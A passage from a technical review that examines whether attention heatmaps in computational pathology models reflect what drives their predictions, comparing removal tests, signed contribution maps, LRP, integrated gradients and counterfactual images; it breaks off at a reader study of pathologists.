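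Zhang and colleagues similarly consider it an improvement that ACMIL spreads its attention over all the normal tissue on tumour-free slides, whereas basic attention concentrated on fat. But if a model gives most of its weight to fat, a pathologist needs to see that. On the slide test_066, the fat shown in red on the heatmap led Kaczmarzyk and colleagues to the cause of a missed cancer.

Ye and colleagues prove that the weighted average of a slide's tiles does not determine the attention weights. Suppose an encoder described each tile by a single number, and three tumour tiles had the values 1, 2 and 3. Giving half the weight to the first and half to the third produces an average of 2, and so does giving all the weight to the second. The classifier would return the same answer in both cases, but one map would highlight two tiles and the other only the tile between them. Real encoders use hundreds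 of numbers per tile, but slides have thousands of tiles, and Ye and colleagues found that different weights could produce the same average on 99% of the CAMELYON16 slides they checked. A penalty that spreads the weights can therefore improve coverage without changing the prediction.

The separation is even wider for SMMILe, whose published maps show the output of the network that labels individual tiles. A tile can therefore be red even if it contributed little to the slide's diagnosis. Training with outlines, as in MS-CLAM, also weakens the best argument for attention maps, which depends on the model being trained without the tumour's location. If developers have trained the attention weights to match experts' outlines, red on the tumour may show only that this training worked.

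## Whether the highlighted tissue produced the prediction

A heatmap can closely match an expert's outline even if the model would make the same prediction without the red tissue. The third claim, that the highlighted tissue produced the prediction, therefore needs a different kind of test from the first two. This test must measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what changes the model's prediction, regardless of what an expert would have marked. The arithmetic of the basic model limits how faithful attention weights can be.

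### Weights have no sign

In the basic attention model, the classifier is often a single linear layer. It multiplies each number in the slide's average, h, by a number fixed during training, adds up the products and then adds a constant, b. A total above zero means "metastasis" and a total below zero means "normal". If u is the list of fixed numbers, the output is u · h + b. Because h is a weighted average of the tiles, we can split the output into a contribution from each tile:

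u · h + b = sum_i a_i (u · h_i) + b

The term u · h_i is the tile's evidence, written e_i in the previous section. A tile's contribution is its evidence multiplied by its attention weight, but the heatmap shows only the weight.

Suppose a slide has three tiles, P, Q and R, and b is zero.

| Tile | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution | Output if the tile is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
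| Q | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 | −0.86 |
| R | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, which gives a 65% probability of metastasis. The reddest tile, P, lowers that probability. The positive result comes entirely from Q, which has half of P's attention weight.

The last column shows why a removal test doesn't simply subtract a tile's contribution. When P goes, its weight passes to the other two tiles, Q's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the output jumps to 3.0, or a 95% probability. In general, removing tile k lowers the output by

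a_k / (1 − a_k) × (e_k − e)

where e is the weighted average of the evidence across the slide, here 0.6. The test therefore compares a tile with the rest of its slide, not with zero. Tile R contributes nothing, but removing it raises the output slightly because it was diluting Q.

Red tissue often works against the prediction in some real models. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained models to predict survival from slides of breast cancer and melanoma. They removed the 1% of tiles with the most attention from the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk. If those tiles had produced the high-risk prediction, the predicted risk should have fallen, but it rose on 102 of 256 breast cancer slides (40%) and 30 of 67 melanoma slides (45%). By the formula above, which holds only roughly for these models, a rise means that the removed tiles indicated less risk than the rest of the slide, though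 not necessarily low risk, so it would be a mistake to read the red tissue on those slides as the most dangerous part.

The same team examined 38 brain tumour slides on which their models had missed a mutation in the gene IDH. Removing the 20% of tiles with the most attention corrected the prediction on only 16% of the slides, while removing 20% chosen by a search corrected it on 76%. The search repeatedly discarded the tile whose removal most raised the predicted probability of a mutation, so it was bound to do better. More surprisingly, the two sets of tiles had a median overlap of 70%. On one slide they shared 89% of their tiles, so maps of the two sets would look almost the same. Yet removing the high-attention set raised the probability from 0.24 to just 0.30, while removing the other set raised it to 0.93.

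### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who study language models had already argued about whether attention explains a prediction. Their models give each word a weight, and people display the weights as a heatmap over the text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither held consistently. For one negative film review, the model's weights highlighted the word "waste", but another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead gave practically the same output.

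Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about other importance measures but objected to the experiment with substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, although the model normally computes those weights with a network trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

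Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This worked on all four of their datasets, though the weights didn't move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. The new weights were also usually less informative. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation, its F1 score on hospital records of diabetes was 0.503, compared with 0.753 with the original weights. They concluded that trained attention captures something about which words matter, but that researchers looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

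Jain and Wallace's criticism applies with more force to TransMIL and other transformers, which mix information between tiles, than to basic attention. Their worst results came from recurrent networks, in which the numbers representing each word include information about the surrounding words. They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average, which is nearly the same design as the basic attention model for slides. They measured how similarly attention and a gradient-based measure ranked the words, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Average agreement on each task was between 0.48 and 0.84 for the simpler network and between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent one. But the gradient measure ignored direction, so even the higher agreement shows only that attention tracks how much a word matters, not which way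 it pushes the answer.

The argument from substitute weights is stronger for slides than for film reviews. The reviews averaged 179 words, whereas a model must combine thousands of tiles from a slide into one probability, and Ye and colleagues found that different weights could produce the same average on nearly every slide they checked. Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer still applies, since the model did use one particular set of weights. They also found that substitutes were harder to find for medical records in which a few words revealed the diagnosis. A slide with one small metastasis resembles those records because it has far fewer interchangeable tiles than a slide with a large tumour.

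Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gave every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks, and they remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shao and colleagues ran what amounts to the same test on slides when they compared plain averaging with attention. Attention made a very large difference on CAMELYON16, but little difference in telling two lung cancers apart. An attention map of a lung tumour may therefore highlight all the right tissue and still explain very little, because the model would do nearly as well without the attention weights.

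Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, finding that attention "noisily predicts" a word's importance but is not a fail-safe guide. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith removed words in ranked order to see how soon the decision flipped, and that ranking words by each weight combined with its gradient worked better than ranking them by weight alone. In a slide model with a linear classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to a tile's weight is that tile's evidence, so multiplying the weight by the gradient gives exactly the signed contribution in the table above.

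### Taking out the tumour

The obvious removal test for a metastasis detector is to take out the tumour. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed every tile that touched an expert's outline of the tumour from the 49 positive test slides in CAMELYON16. A model that depends on tumour should then classify all 49 as negative.

The model built on the UNI encoder had classified every original test slide correctly, but it still called 27% of the slides positive after the tumour was removed. Among slides that had contained macrometastases, the figure was 41%. The models built on Phikon, RetCCL, CTransPath and Virchow2 called 8–14% of the slides positive. To find out what the UNI model was responding to, the team also removed a margin of tissue around the tumour and widened it step by step.

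| Margin removed around the tumour | Still positive, all 49 slides | Still positive, 22 slides with macrometastases |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27% | 41% |
| 64 micrometres | 22% | 32% |
| 128 micrometres | 20% | 27% |
| 256 micrometres | 14% | 18% |
| 1,024 micrometres | 12% | 14% |

Removing a quarter of a millimetre of surrounding tissue eliminated about half of the remaining positive predictions. Widening the margin had little effect on the other models.

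The team then did the reverse and added rings of tissue from around each tumour to the 80 normal slides. A ring about a millimetre wide, starting at the tumour's outline, made the UNI model's average prediction positive for 10 of the 49 tumours and the Phikon model's for 5. A ring only 64 micrometres wide, starting 256 micrometres outside the outline, still did so for 5 tumours with UNI and 3 with Phikon.

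Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suggest that metastases may change the tissue around them in ways the UNI model has learned to recognise, or that the model has learned a poor boundary between positive and negative slides. Unmarked tumour could also explain the result. CAMELYON16's outlines have known gaps, and a few cancer cells outside the line would count as surrounding tissue in this experiment. To find out, a pathologist would need to check the tissue in the rings that triggered a positive answer.

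Even so, the UNI model gave a positive prediction from the tumour alone on 48 of the 49 slides. On some slides, then, either the tumour or the remaining tissue would have been enough, so the prediction can't be attributed to just one of them. A heatmap that is red on the tumour highlights tissue that could justify the diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made the same diagnosis without that tissue. If it would have, the model might also diagnose cancer on a slide with similar surrounding tissue and no tumour.

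### Artefacts that attention finds, and one that it missed

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately built the clearest case of a misleading heatmap. They added a blue square, 768 micrometres on each side, to every normal slide in CAMELYON16 but not to the metastatic slides, imitating a pathologist's pen mark. They then trained a new attention model with UNI. The square alone was enough to distinguish the two classes, and the model classified every test slide correctly.

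On metastatic slides, the model's attention map highlighted the tumour, as a pathologist would expect, but removing the tumour did not change the predictions. The team also searched one metastatic slide for the tiles that most supported the positive answer, and no tile changed the predicted probability by more than 0.02. In a model trained on the unaltered slides, the largest effect was 0.09, and the influential tiles lay inside the tumour. The two models differed in the same way on five more slides.

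*Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) also planted artefacts in CAMELYON16, using blurring, red pen lines or the words "Clever Hans", the name of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's cues. They varied the number of tiles and slides with the artefact. As the artefacts became more common, the models classified better, which confirmed that they were using the shortcut, and their attention generally moved towards the altered tiles. How well attention identified those tiles depended on the type of artefact and the number of tiles altered.

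The standard for success was fairly low. Albuquerque and colleagues tested only slides on which the artefact had changed the model's answer, and examined the 20% of tiles with the most attention. A slide passed if altered tiles were more common in that group than on the whole slide. If half of a slide's tiles had pen marks, it would pass with marks on 51% of the top tiles. The results show that attention tends to be higher on an artefact the model is using, but not that a person looking at the map would spot it.

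The outcomes probably differed because the artefacts were in different kinds of slide. Albuquerque and colleagues put theirs in metastatic slides, so a positive answer depended on an artefact in the image, which the model could weight highly. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues put theirs in normal slides, so a positive answer depended on the absence of a blue square. No single tile can show that the whole slide lacks a square, but some tiles must still receive attention because the weights sum to one.

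The formula for the output shows how this can happen. Suppose the constant b is +4, blue tiles have evidence of −8 and all other tiles, including tumour, have evidence of 0. On a normal slide, the blue square gets nearly all the attention, so the output is close to −4, or a 2% probability of metastasis. On a metastatic slide, the output is +4, or 98%, however the model distributes its attention. The label of a metastatic slide also has no influence on the attention weights during training, because every tile has the same evidence. The scoring network may still favour tumour because tumour looks unusual in a lymph node, or because it learned to do so before the model came to rely on the blue square. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

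This explanation fits both results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Albuquerque and colleagues used an older type of encoder and often altered a large share of the tiles, whereas the blue square covered 36 tiles on slides that averaged about 10,000. Planting the same artefact first in one class and then in the other would show whether the explanation or these differences account for the results. Until then, anyone checking a metastasis detector for shortcuts should also examine its maps of normal slides, where the blue square would be bright red if this explanation is right.

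### Attention against other maps in 60 settings

These experiments concern a few models, and most involve deliberate tampering. In March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on ten datasets, with tasks that included detecting tumours and predicting lung cancer type, gene mutations, gene activity and survival. For each dataset and each of two encoders, they trained basic attention models, transformers and models based on Mamba, a network that processes the tiles as a sequence. In each of these 60 settings, they compared attention with five other ways of scoring tiles and with a random map.

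For every slide and every map, the researchers sorted the tiles by score and divided them into 100 groups. They removed the groups one after another, starting with the highest scores, and recorded the model's output after each step. Then they did the same starting with the lowest scores. If a map is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first run and stay high for longer in the second, so the area between the two curves measures faithfulness. The test also works for predictions where nobody can outline the relevant tissue.

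The three-tile slide shows how attention can fail this test. The table gives the model's output as the tiles disappear in four different orders.

| Tiles removed | Attention, highest first | Attention, lowest first | Evidence, highest first | Evidence, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.67 | −0.86 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

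To get the area, we add up each column, subtract the highest-first total from the lowest-first total and divide by the three steps. The result is 3.0 for evidence and −1.1 for attention. A random order would average zero. Attention does worse than that on this slide because its top tile counts against the prediction.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the seven maps on each slide from 1 (most faithful) to 7 and averaged the ranks. The best three methods were Single (which runs the model on one tile at a time), layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, with mean ranks of 1.8, 2.1 and 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The gap between the two groups was large for nearly every kind of model and task, and in several settings attention was little better than the random map.

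In one of their examples, a basic attention model predicted a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer. Its attention map highlighted much the same structures as the better maps, but it didn't show which tissue raised the prediction and which lowered it. In another example, a transformer predicted survival from kidney cancer slides, and its attention map highlighted considerably different structures from the better maps.

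Attention did better in classification than in predicting survival or a continuous score, and it did best on CAMELYON16. For one basic attention model and one Mamba model on that dataset, attention and integrated gradients did not differ significantly in faithfulness. These were the only two of the 60 settings in which the better and worse groups of methods were not fully separated, and attention was still less faithful than the other two leading methods. The models were also nearly perfect on CAMELYON16, with average AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00.

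The sign argument is a plausible explanation. In a good metastasis detector, tumour is strong evidence for "positive" and most other tissue is weak evidence either way, so the tiles with high weights tend to be the ones with large positive contributions. A survival model has to balance tissue that suggests a good outcome against tissue that suggests a bad one, and both may need high weights. Attention maps are therefore most defensible for tumour detection, where a pathologist can most easily check the answer without them, and least defensible for predictions that nobody can check by eye.

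### Whether removal is a fair test

All of this evidence depends on removing or adding tiles. This method avoids the main objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment, because the model recalculates its own attention weights instead of using weights that somebody else chose. It also avoids a problem with ordinary photographs, where covering part of the picture with a grey box creates an image unlike anything in the training data. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models don't have this problem because they accept any number of tiles. They trained their own models on samples of 2,048 tiles per slide, so the training data already included incomplete slides.

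That argument is convincing when a few tiles are missing, but less so near the end of the process. A random sample keeps roughly the original mixture of tissue, but the last group in a sorted removal contains only the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 1% of tiles, which no real slide resembles. After the final step no tiles remain, and the researchers have to give the model a list of zeros. Part of the area between the curves therefore reflects how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their altered slides may not be biologically plausible. One example is a lymph node that has the surroundings of a large metastasis but no metastasis.

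Removal can also understate the importance of tissue when other tissue carries the same information. In the earlier four-tile example, tumour tile A supplies 3.5 of the total output of 3.99, but removing it lowers the probability of metastasis only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Removing tiles in groups, as both teams did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because tissue outside the group may still carry the same information.

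A large relative change can be small in absolute terms. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed tiles rich in immune cells from breast cancer slides with low predicted risk, the predicted risk rose by 179%, but only from 0.002 to 0.005, far below the average of 0.37 on high-risk slides. The increase is consistent with what doctors know about immune cells and survival, but these cells were clearly not the only reason for the low-risk predictions.

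The benchmark is itself biased, because it rewards maps that predict what happens when tiles are removed, and Single scores each tile by running the model without the others. Some of Single's lead may come from this similarity. But attention also did much worse than layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, which don't work by removing tiles. The benchmark also tests something close to what a pathologist wants to know when shown red tissue as the reason for a prediction, which is how the prediction changes without that tissue.

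### Shortcuts inside the tumour

Removal tests can detect a shortcut only if it lies in different tiles from the real signal. A pen mark usually does, but some shortcuts are part of the tumour's own appearance. In 2026 Muhammad Dawood and colleagues used more than 8,000 samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers to study models that predict a cancer's molecular features from H&E slides. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of a model for mutations in the gene BRAF. These mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict a BRAF mutation from the appearance of the instability without recognising the mutation itself.

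Such a model's heatmap could pass both an expert's inspection and a removal test, because the red tissue would be tumour and removing it would change the prediction. But the heatmap would not show which property of the tumour the model had used. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the team's warning that confusing the two features "would misguide treatment selection".

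Dawood and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients instead of tiles. When they tested models only on tumours that all had microsatellite instability, or only on high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially because the models could no longer use the shortcut to tell patients apart. For some predictions, the models' overall accuracy was just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign, gave about 75%.

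## Other ways to map a model's evidence

Some other maps can show whether a tile raises or lowers the prediction, which attention weights cannot. In the 60-setting comparison, three methods (Single, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients) were more faithful than attention. The alternatives measure different things and need very different amounts of computation, and most of them show tumour that the model didn't use as dark, just as attention does.

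### One tile for the prediction and one against it

Suppose a lymph-node slide has two tiles with equal attention weights. Tile M contains metastasis, and tile N contains a germinal centre, a normal immune structure that Sun and colleagues listed among the causes of false positives. As in the earlier three-tile example, each tile's contribution is its weight multiplied by its evidence.

| Tile | Tissue | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution |
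|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | metastasis | 0.5 | +6 | +3 |
| N | germinal centre | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

The output is +2, or an 88% probability of metastasis. An attention map would give both tiles the same colour, and a pathologist might worry that the model had treated the germinal centre as cancer. A signed map, with red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones, would show that the germinal centre counted as evidence against cancer. If N's evidence were +2 instead, the attention map would look the same, but the worry would be justified, because the model might then classify a healthy node with many germinal centres as cancerous.

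This calculation needs a linear classifier. If the classifier is a network with several layers, its output no longer divides neatly among the tiles. Suppose a classifier subtracts 1 from its input and returns zero if the result is negative. Two tiles that each add 0.8 to the average produce an output of 0.6, but either amount alone would produce zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the 0.6 between them.

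Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, avoid this problem by changing the model. The usual model adds up the weighted tiles and then applies the classifier f. Theirs applies f to each weighted tile and then adds up the results:

usual model: output = f(sum_i a_i h_i)

additive model: output = sum_i f(a_i h_i)

Each term in the second sum is one tile's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the output. If there are several possible diagnoses, each tile contributes separately to each one.

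Javed and colleagues also tested whether this map matches the tumour better than attention does. They compared the contributions and the attention weights from the same trained model against a pathologist's outlines of all the cancer on the CAMELYON16 test slides. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of coverage, was 0.42 for the contributions and 0.36 for attention. At each map's best threshold, the F1 score (the same quantity as Dice) was 0.47 for the contributions and 0.43 for attention. The gain was small and reported without error bars, and the model was weak by current standards, with a slide-level AUC of 0.846.

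The contributions were more useful for tracing errors. On one normal slide that the model had classified as cancerous, the attention map did not reveal the cause, but the contributions pointed to germinal centres. The team found the same pattern on several other slides. On a kidney slide, the contributions showed that the model had misclassified adrenal gland as one type of kidney cancer, although it had correctly identified another type elsewhere on the slide.

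Javed and colleagues prove that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values, which divide a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. This holds only if the attention weights stay fixed when tiles are missing. With fixed weights, the Shapley values of M and N are +3 and −1. If the model recalculates the weights, as it does in a removal test, M alone gives +6 and N alone gives −2, and the Shapley values become +5 and −3. The contributions describe exactly how the model reached its total, but they don't predict how removing a tile would change it.

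An additive model can also be less accurate, because its classifier can't respond to combinations of tiles. With the classifier that subtracts 1, the additive version would return zero for the two tiles. But the additive models in the 2022 study classified slides about as well as the originals or better. Afonso and colleagues found that an additive model did slightly worse than basic attention at detecting lung tumours (an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.971) and worse by a wider margin at predicting TP53 mutations in breast cancer at 10× magnification (0.624 compared with 0.711).

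Their second additive model differed only in its attention layer and detected lung tumours about equally well, with an AUC of 0.963. On most slides, though, it assigned positive contributions to only a small part of the tissue, while the first model assigned them to most tiles. Both maps described their own models exactly, so at least one must have been a poor guide to where the tumour was, but no pathologist had checked which.

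### Tracing a prediction back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces signed contributions for a model that somebody has already trained. It starts from the output and works backwards, and at each layer it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it:

r_i = sum_j (q_ij / sum_k q_kj) r_j

Here q_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and r_j is the relevance that unit j has already received. The shares add up to one, so the tiles' relevances add up to the output, apart from any constants in the layers. The calculation takes only one forward and one backward pass, but someone has to choose a suitable rule for each type of layer.

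*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to slide models by treating the attention weights as constants when passing relevance backwards through the model. For tiles M and N, this gives +3 and −1, the same as the simple multiplication. LRP is more useful for transformers such as TransMIL, where that multiplication isn't possible.

In one example, a TransMIL model wrongly gave a head and neck tumour a near-zero probability of being associated with human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP map was red along the tumour's border and blue over much of its interior. Unlike on an attention map, blue on an LRP map marks tissue that counted against HPV, while tissue that hardly counted has a value near zero. The model had therefore found some evidence of HPV, but stronger evidence against it. A pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes at the border, which is a known but inconsistent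 sign of HPV. The attention map did not distinguish the border from the interior.

Hense and colleagues then removed tiles from correctly classified slides, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the model's prediction score over the process. A lower average means a more faithful map. The table shows their results for detecting metastases in CAMELYON16 and predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer.

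| Map | CAMELYON16, basic attention | CAMELYON16, TransMIL | TP53, basic attention | TP53, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Single | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

LRP did best in all four columns. Integrated gradients did well with basic attention but was no better than random for TransMIL's mutation predictions. This is surprising because integrated gradients ranked third of seven in the later 60-setting comparison, which also included transformers. The method's reliability may depend on the model or on how researchers set it up.

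One choice in setting it up is the reference input. Integrated gradients compares the slide with a reference, x′, by moving from the reference to the real slide x in small steps. At each step it calculates how sensitive the output F is to each number in the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the map accounts for the difference between this slide's output and the reference's output. Computing the scores takes one gradient calculation per step. A tile identical to its reference scores zero whatever it contains, because x_i − x′_i is zero.

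In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) found the usual references unsatisfactory for slides, because a list of zeros may not be neutral to the model and the average of a whole collection tends to resemble its most common class. For a tumour slide, they therefore take the reference tiles from normal slides. They also replace the model's output with the squared distance between its outputs for the slide and the reference. This emphasises tissue that separates the classes, but a squared distance is never negative, so the total no longer shows which diagnosis the output moved towards. Judging from example images, they report that the maps align closely with the tumour outlines in CAMELYON16.

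The recommendations in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (August 2026) list stable and fine-grained results as a strength of LRP. They also say that attention highlights "decision-driving patches", a stronger claim than the removal tests support.

### Running the model on chosen tiles

The Single method runs the model on one tile at a time. In a basic attention model, that tile then has a weight of 1, so the output is the tile's evidence plus any constant. This takes one run per tile, and the slides that Hense and colleagues used averaged 10,454 tiles.

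Single can't detect evidence that depends on other tiles. On the HPV slide, it gave every tile a score between 0.95 and 0.97, although the model's score for the whole slide was close to zero. Hense and colleagues also tested it on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits should count for or against the answer. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out both kinds. With basic attention models, Single scored 0.89 when each digit always counted in the same direction, but 0.73 when a digit counted only if a neighbouring number was also present. LRP's score also fell between the two tasks, from 0.91 to 0.77.

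The opposite approach, removing one tile at a time, also takes one run per tile but misses evidence that other tiles duplicate. Searching for groups of tiles reduces that problem but takes much more computation. If a search removes 2,000 of 10,000 tiles and retests every remaining tile before each removal, it needs about 18 million runs for one slide. MILLI samples many combinations of tiles, and its computation grows with the square of the number of tiles. Hense and colleagues considered this infeasible for whole slides.

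*GCE-MIL*, from May 2026, instead trains the model to rely on a small set of tiles that a user can inspect. It defines three properties of a good set:

- It is sufficient if the model gives nearly the same output from those tiles alone.
- It is necessary if the output changes substantially without them.
- It is recoverable if the model gives nearly the same output with the final yes-or-no selection as with the graded selection it used in training.

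To find such a set, an extra network gives each tile a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The network is guided partly by eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation". In an attention model, the gate multiplies the tile's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Training penalises an average gate above 0.05. Afterwards, software keeps the tiles with gates above 0.5 and adds others until the selection represents every description well enough.

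Across nine collections and nine types of model, keeping only the most attended tiles lowered the performance score by 0.078, while removing them lowered it by only 0.033. The attended tiles were therefore neither fully sufficient nor very necessary. Keeping only the tiles that *GCE-MIL* selected raised the score by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. However, *GCE-MIL* trains its gates together with the rest of the model. This produces a new model that depends on fewer tiles, so the gates can't explain a prediction from a model that a hospital already uses.

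### Images of tissue that would change the prediction

All these maps show where the evidence is, but not which feature of the tissue matters. A counterfactual image shows how the tissue would have to look for the model to give a different answer. Such images could help reveal shortcuts inside the tumour.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi, a system that reduces a tile to 512 numbers, from which a diffusion model (a network that makes images by gradually removing noise) can rebuild the tile. MoPaDi calculates which change in those numbers most increases the score for another diagnosis, shifts the numbers in that direction and rebuilds the image. A pathologist can then compare the original and altered tiles.

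The team applied this to a model that predicts microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. As they pushed tiles towards a positive prediction, the glands disappeared, the tumour became more solid and mucin increased, all of which pathologists already associate with the condition. Three pathologists marked the features they saw in 52 such pairs. The median output rose by 8.9, and the team estimated that 7.4 of this came from tissue structure and 1.1 from staining colour. The model was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.73.

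Counterfactuals can also show when a model ignores features that a pathologist would use. Žigutytė and colleagues altered image tiles of squamous lung cancers until the model classified them as adenocarcinomas, but some of the altered tiles still had clearly squamous features. They suggest that the model gave more weight to something else.

In a blinded test of MoPaDi's synthetic tiles, four raters each judged 300 tiles and mistook 41.7% of the synthetic ones for real. This supports the images' realism, but the test didn't measure whether they explain the model correctly. MoPaDi also alters only the five most influential tiles on each slide, all from tumour that experts have already outlined. It then checks whether the model's prediction for each tile changes when that tile is the only input. A new dataset currently requires a new image generator, which the team trained on four to eight high-end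 graphics processors.

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole slides. The system learned 12,288 visual concepts, many of which correspond to recognisable tissue patterns, from 141 million tiles. It selects a concept associated with the target diagnosis, adds it to the tiles with the most attention, and blends the edits into the surrounding tissue. In the whole-slide analysis, the average predicted probability of tumour rose from about 0.02 to 0.72 after about 50 tiles were edited, and to 0.99 after about 140. Changing a prediction from HPV-negative to HPV-positive took much more editing, covering half of the tissue.

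Six pathologists, two per case, reviewed 30 cases without knowing which images were edited. In 58 of 60 assessments, they found the edited image more consistent with the target diagnosis than the original. This is a fairly easy test, since the software had added features of that diagnosis. In 55 of 60, they rated the edited image as more plausible than images from two simpler versions of the method. Neither result shows that the images help a pathologist decide whether to trust a prediction. Žigutytė and colleagues describe a comparison with attention heatmaps as an important next step.

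### The unused part of the tumour

A more faithful map doesn't necessarily show more of the tumour. In the four-tile slide from earlier sections, tumour tiles A and B each have evidence of +4, but A has most of the weight. The table compares four ways of mapping that slide.

| Tile | Tissue | Attention weight | Single | Signed contribution | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
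| A | tumour | 0.88 | +4 | +3.52 | −0.09 |
| B | tumour | 0.12 | +4 | +0.48 | −0.002 |
| C and D (each) | normal | 0.001 | −4 | −0.003 | +0.006 |

A map of the signed contributions, which LRP would also give here, shows B as faintly beside A as the attention map does. This is accurate, because B contributed little to the output. Removing one tile at a time is even less help in finding B, because A can make up for its loss. Removing a normal tile changes the output more than removing B does.

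Single is the only method that makes A and B look alike, because it ignores the model's attention weights. It may therefore reveal tumour that the model recognises but barely uses, but it also exaggerates B's part in this prediction.

A model might base its prediction on 20 tiles in one corner of a 400-tile tumour. A faithful map would leave the other 380 dark, and any method that coloured them red would misrepresent the prediction. The selection rule in *GCE-MIL* favours selecting only a few of many similar tiles. If one selected tile represents a description with a score of 0.9, a second equally good tile raises the total to 0.99, which is above the target of 0.95. A third tile is then not needed, however much similar tumour remains.

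A prediction may also have several equally good explanations. On 73% of the validation slides in BRACS, a breast tissue dataset, *GCE-MIL* found at least two separate sets of eight tiles, each enough on its own to preserve a basic attention model's prediction. On half of the slides, it found at least three. A map of one such set would show enough tissue to account for the prediction but leave other diagnostic tissue dark.

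### Finding the tumour with a separate model

A segmentation model is better suited to showing a pathologist where the tumour is. It learns from experts' outlines to label each small area, or each pixel, as tumour or other tissue. Missing part of a tumour therefore counts as an error in training, even if the rest would be enough to classify the slide. However, somebody has to draw the outlines, and the model can still miss tumour that looks unlike its training examples.

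A segmentation map doesn't explain the slide classifier's prediction, because it comes from a different model with different training. On slide test_066, a segmentation model could outline the metastasis perfectly even though the classifier classified the slide as negative because of the fat. In the experiment with the blue square, it could outline every metastasis even though removing the tumour didn't change the classifier's predictions. For a model that predicts a mutation, the outline would show where the cancer is, but not which of the cancer's features led to the prediction.

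The two kinds of map are most useful side by side. If the segmentation model outlines a deposit that the classifier's map shows as contributing almost nothing, the pathologist knows to examine it directly. A researcher can also remove the outlined tissue and rerun the classifier to test whether its prediction depended on the tumour, without outlining the slide by hand.

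## What heatmaps do to pathologists' judgement and trust

The fourth claim is that a pathologist who sees the heatmap can judge when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. Tests on the model alone can't settle this, because an unfaithful map might still help by making a pathologist look again at a difficult spot, and a faithful one might make a wrong answer more persuasive. A direct test would have pathologists read the same slides unaided, with the model's answer, and with both the answer and the map. Two reader studies gave pathologists a heatmap, but both compared unaided reading only with reading aided by the answer and map together, so their results don't separate the map's effect from the answer's.

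### Reading slides with a heatmap on the screen

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested an attention model for biopsies of the larynx. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals each diagnosed 115 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, once unaided and once with AI. They classified each slide as tissue without dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. In the AI session, the screen showed the model's diagnosis, a confidence score and an attention heatmap that they could switch on and off.

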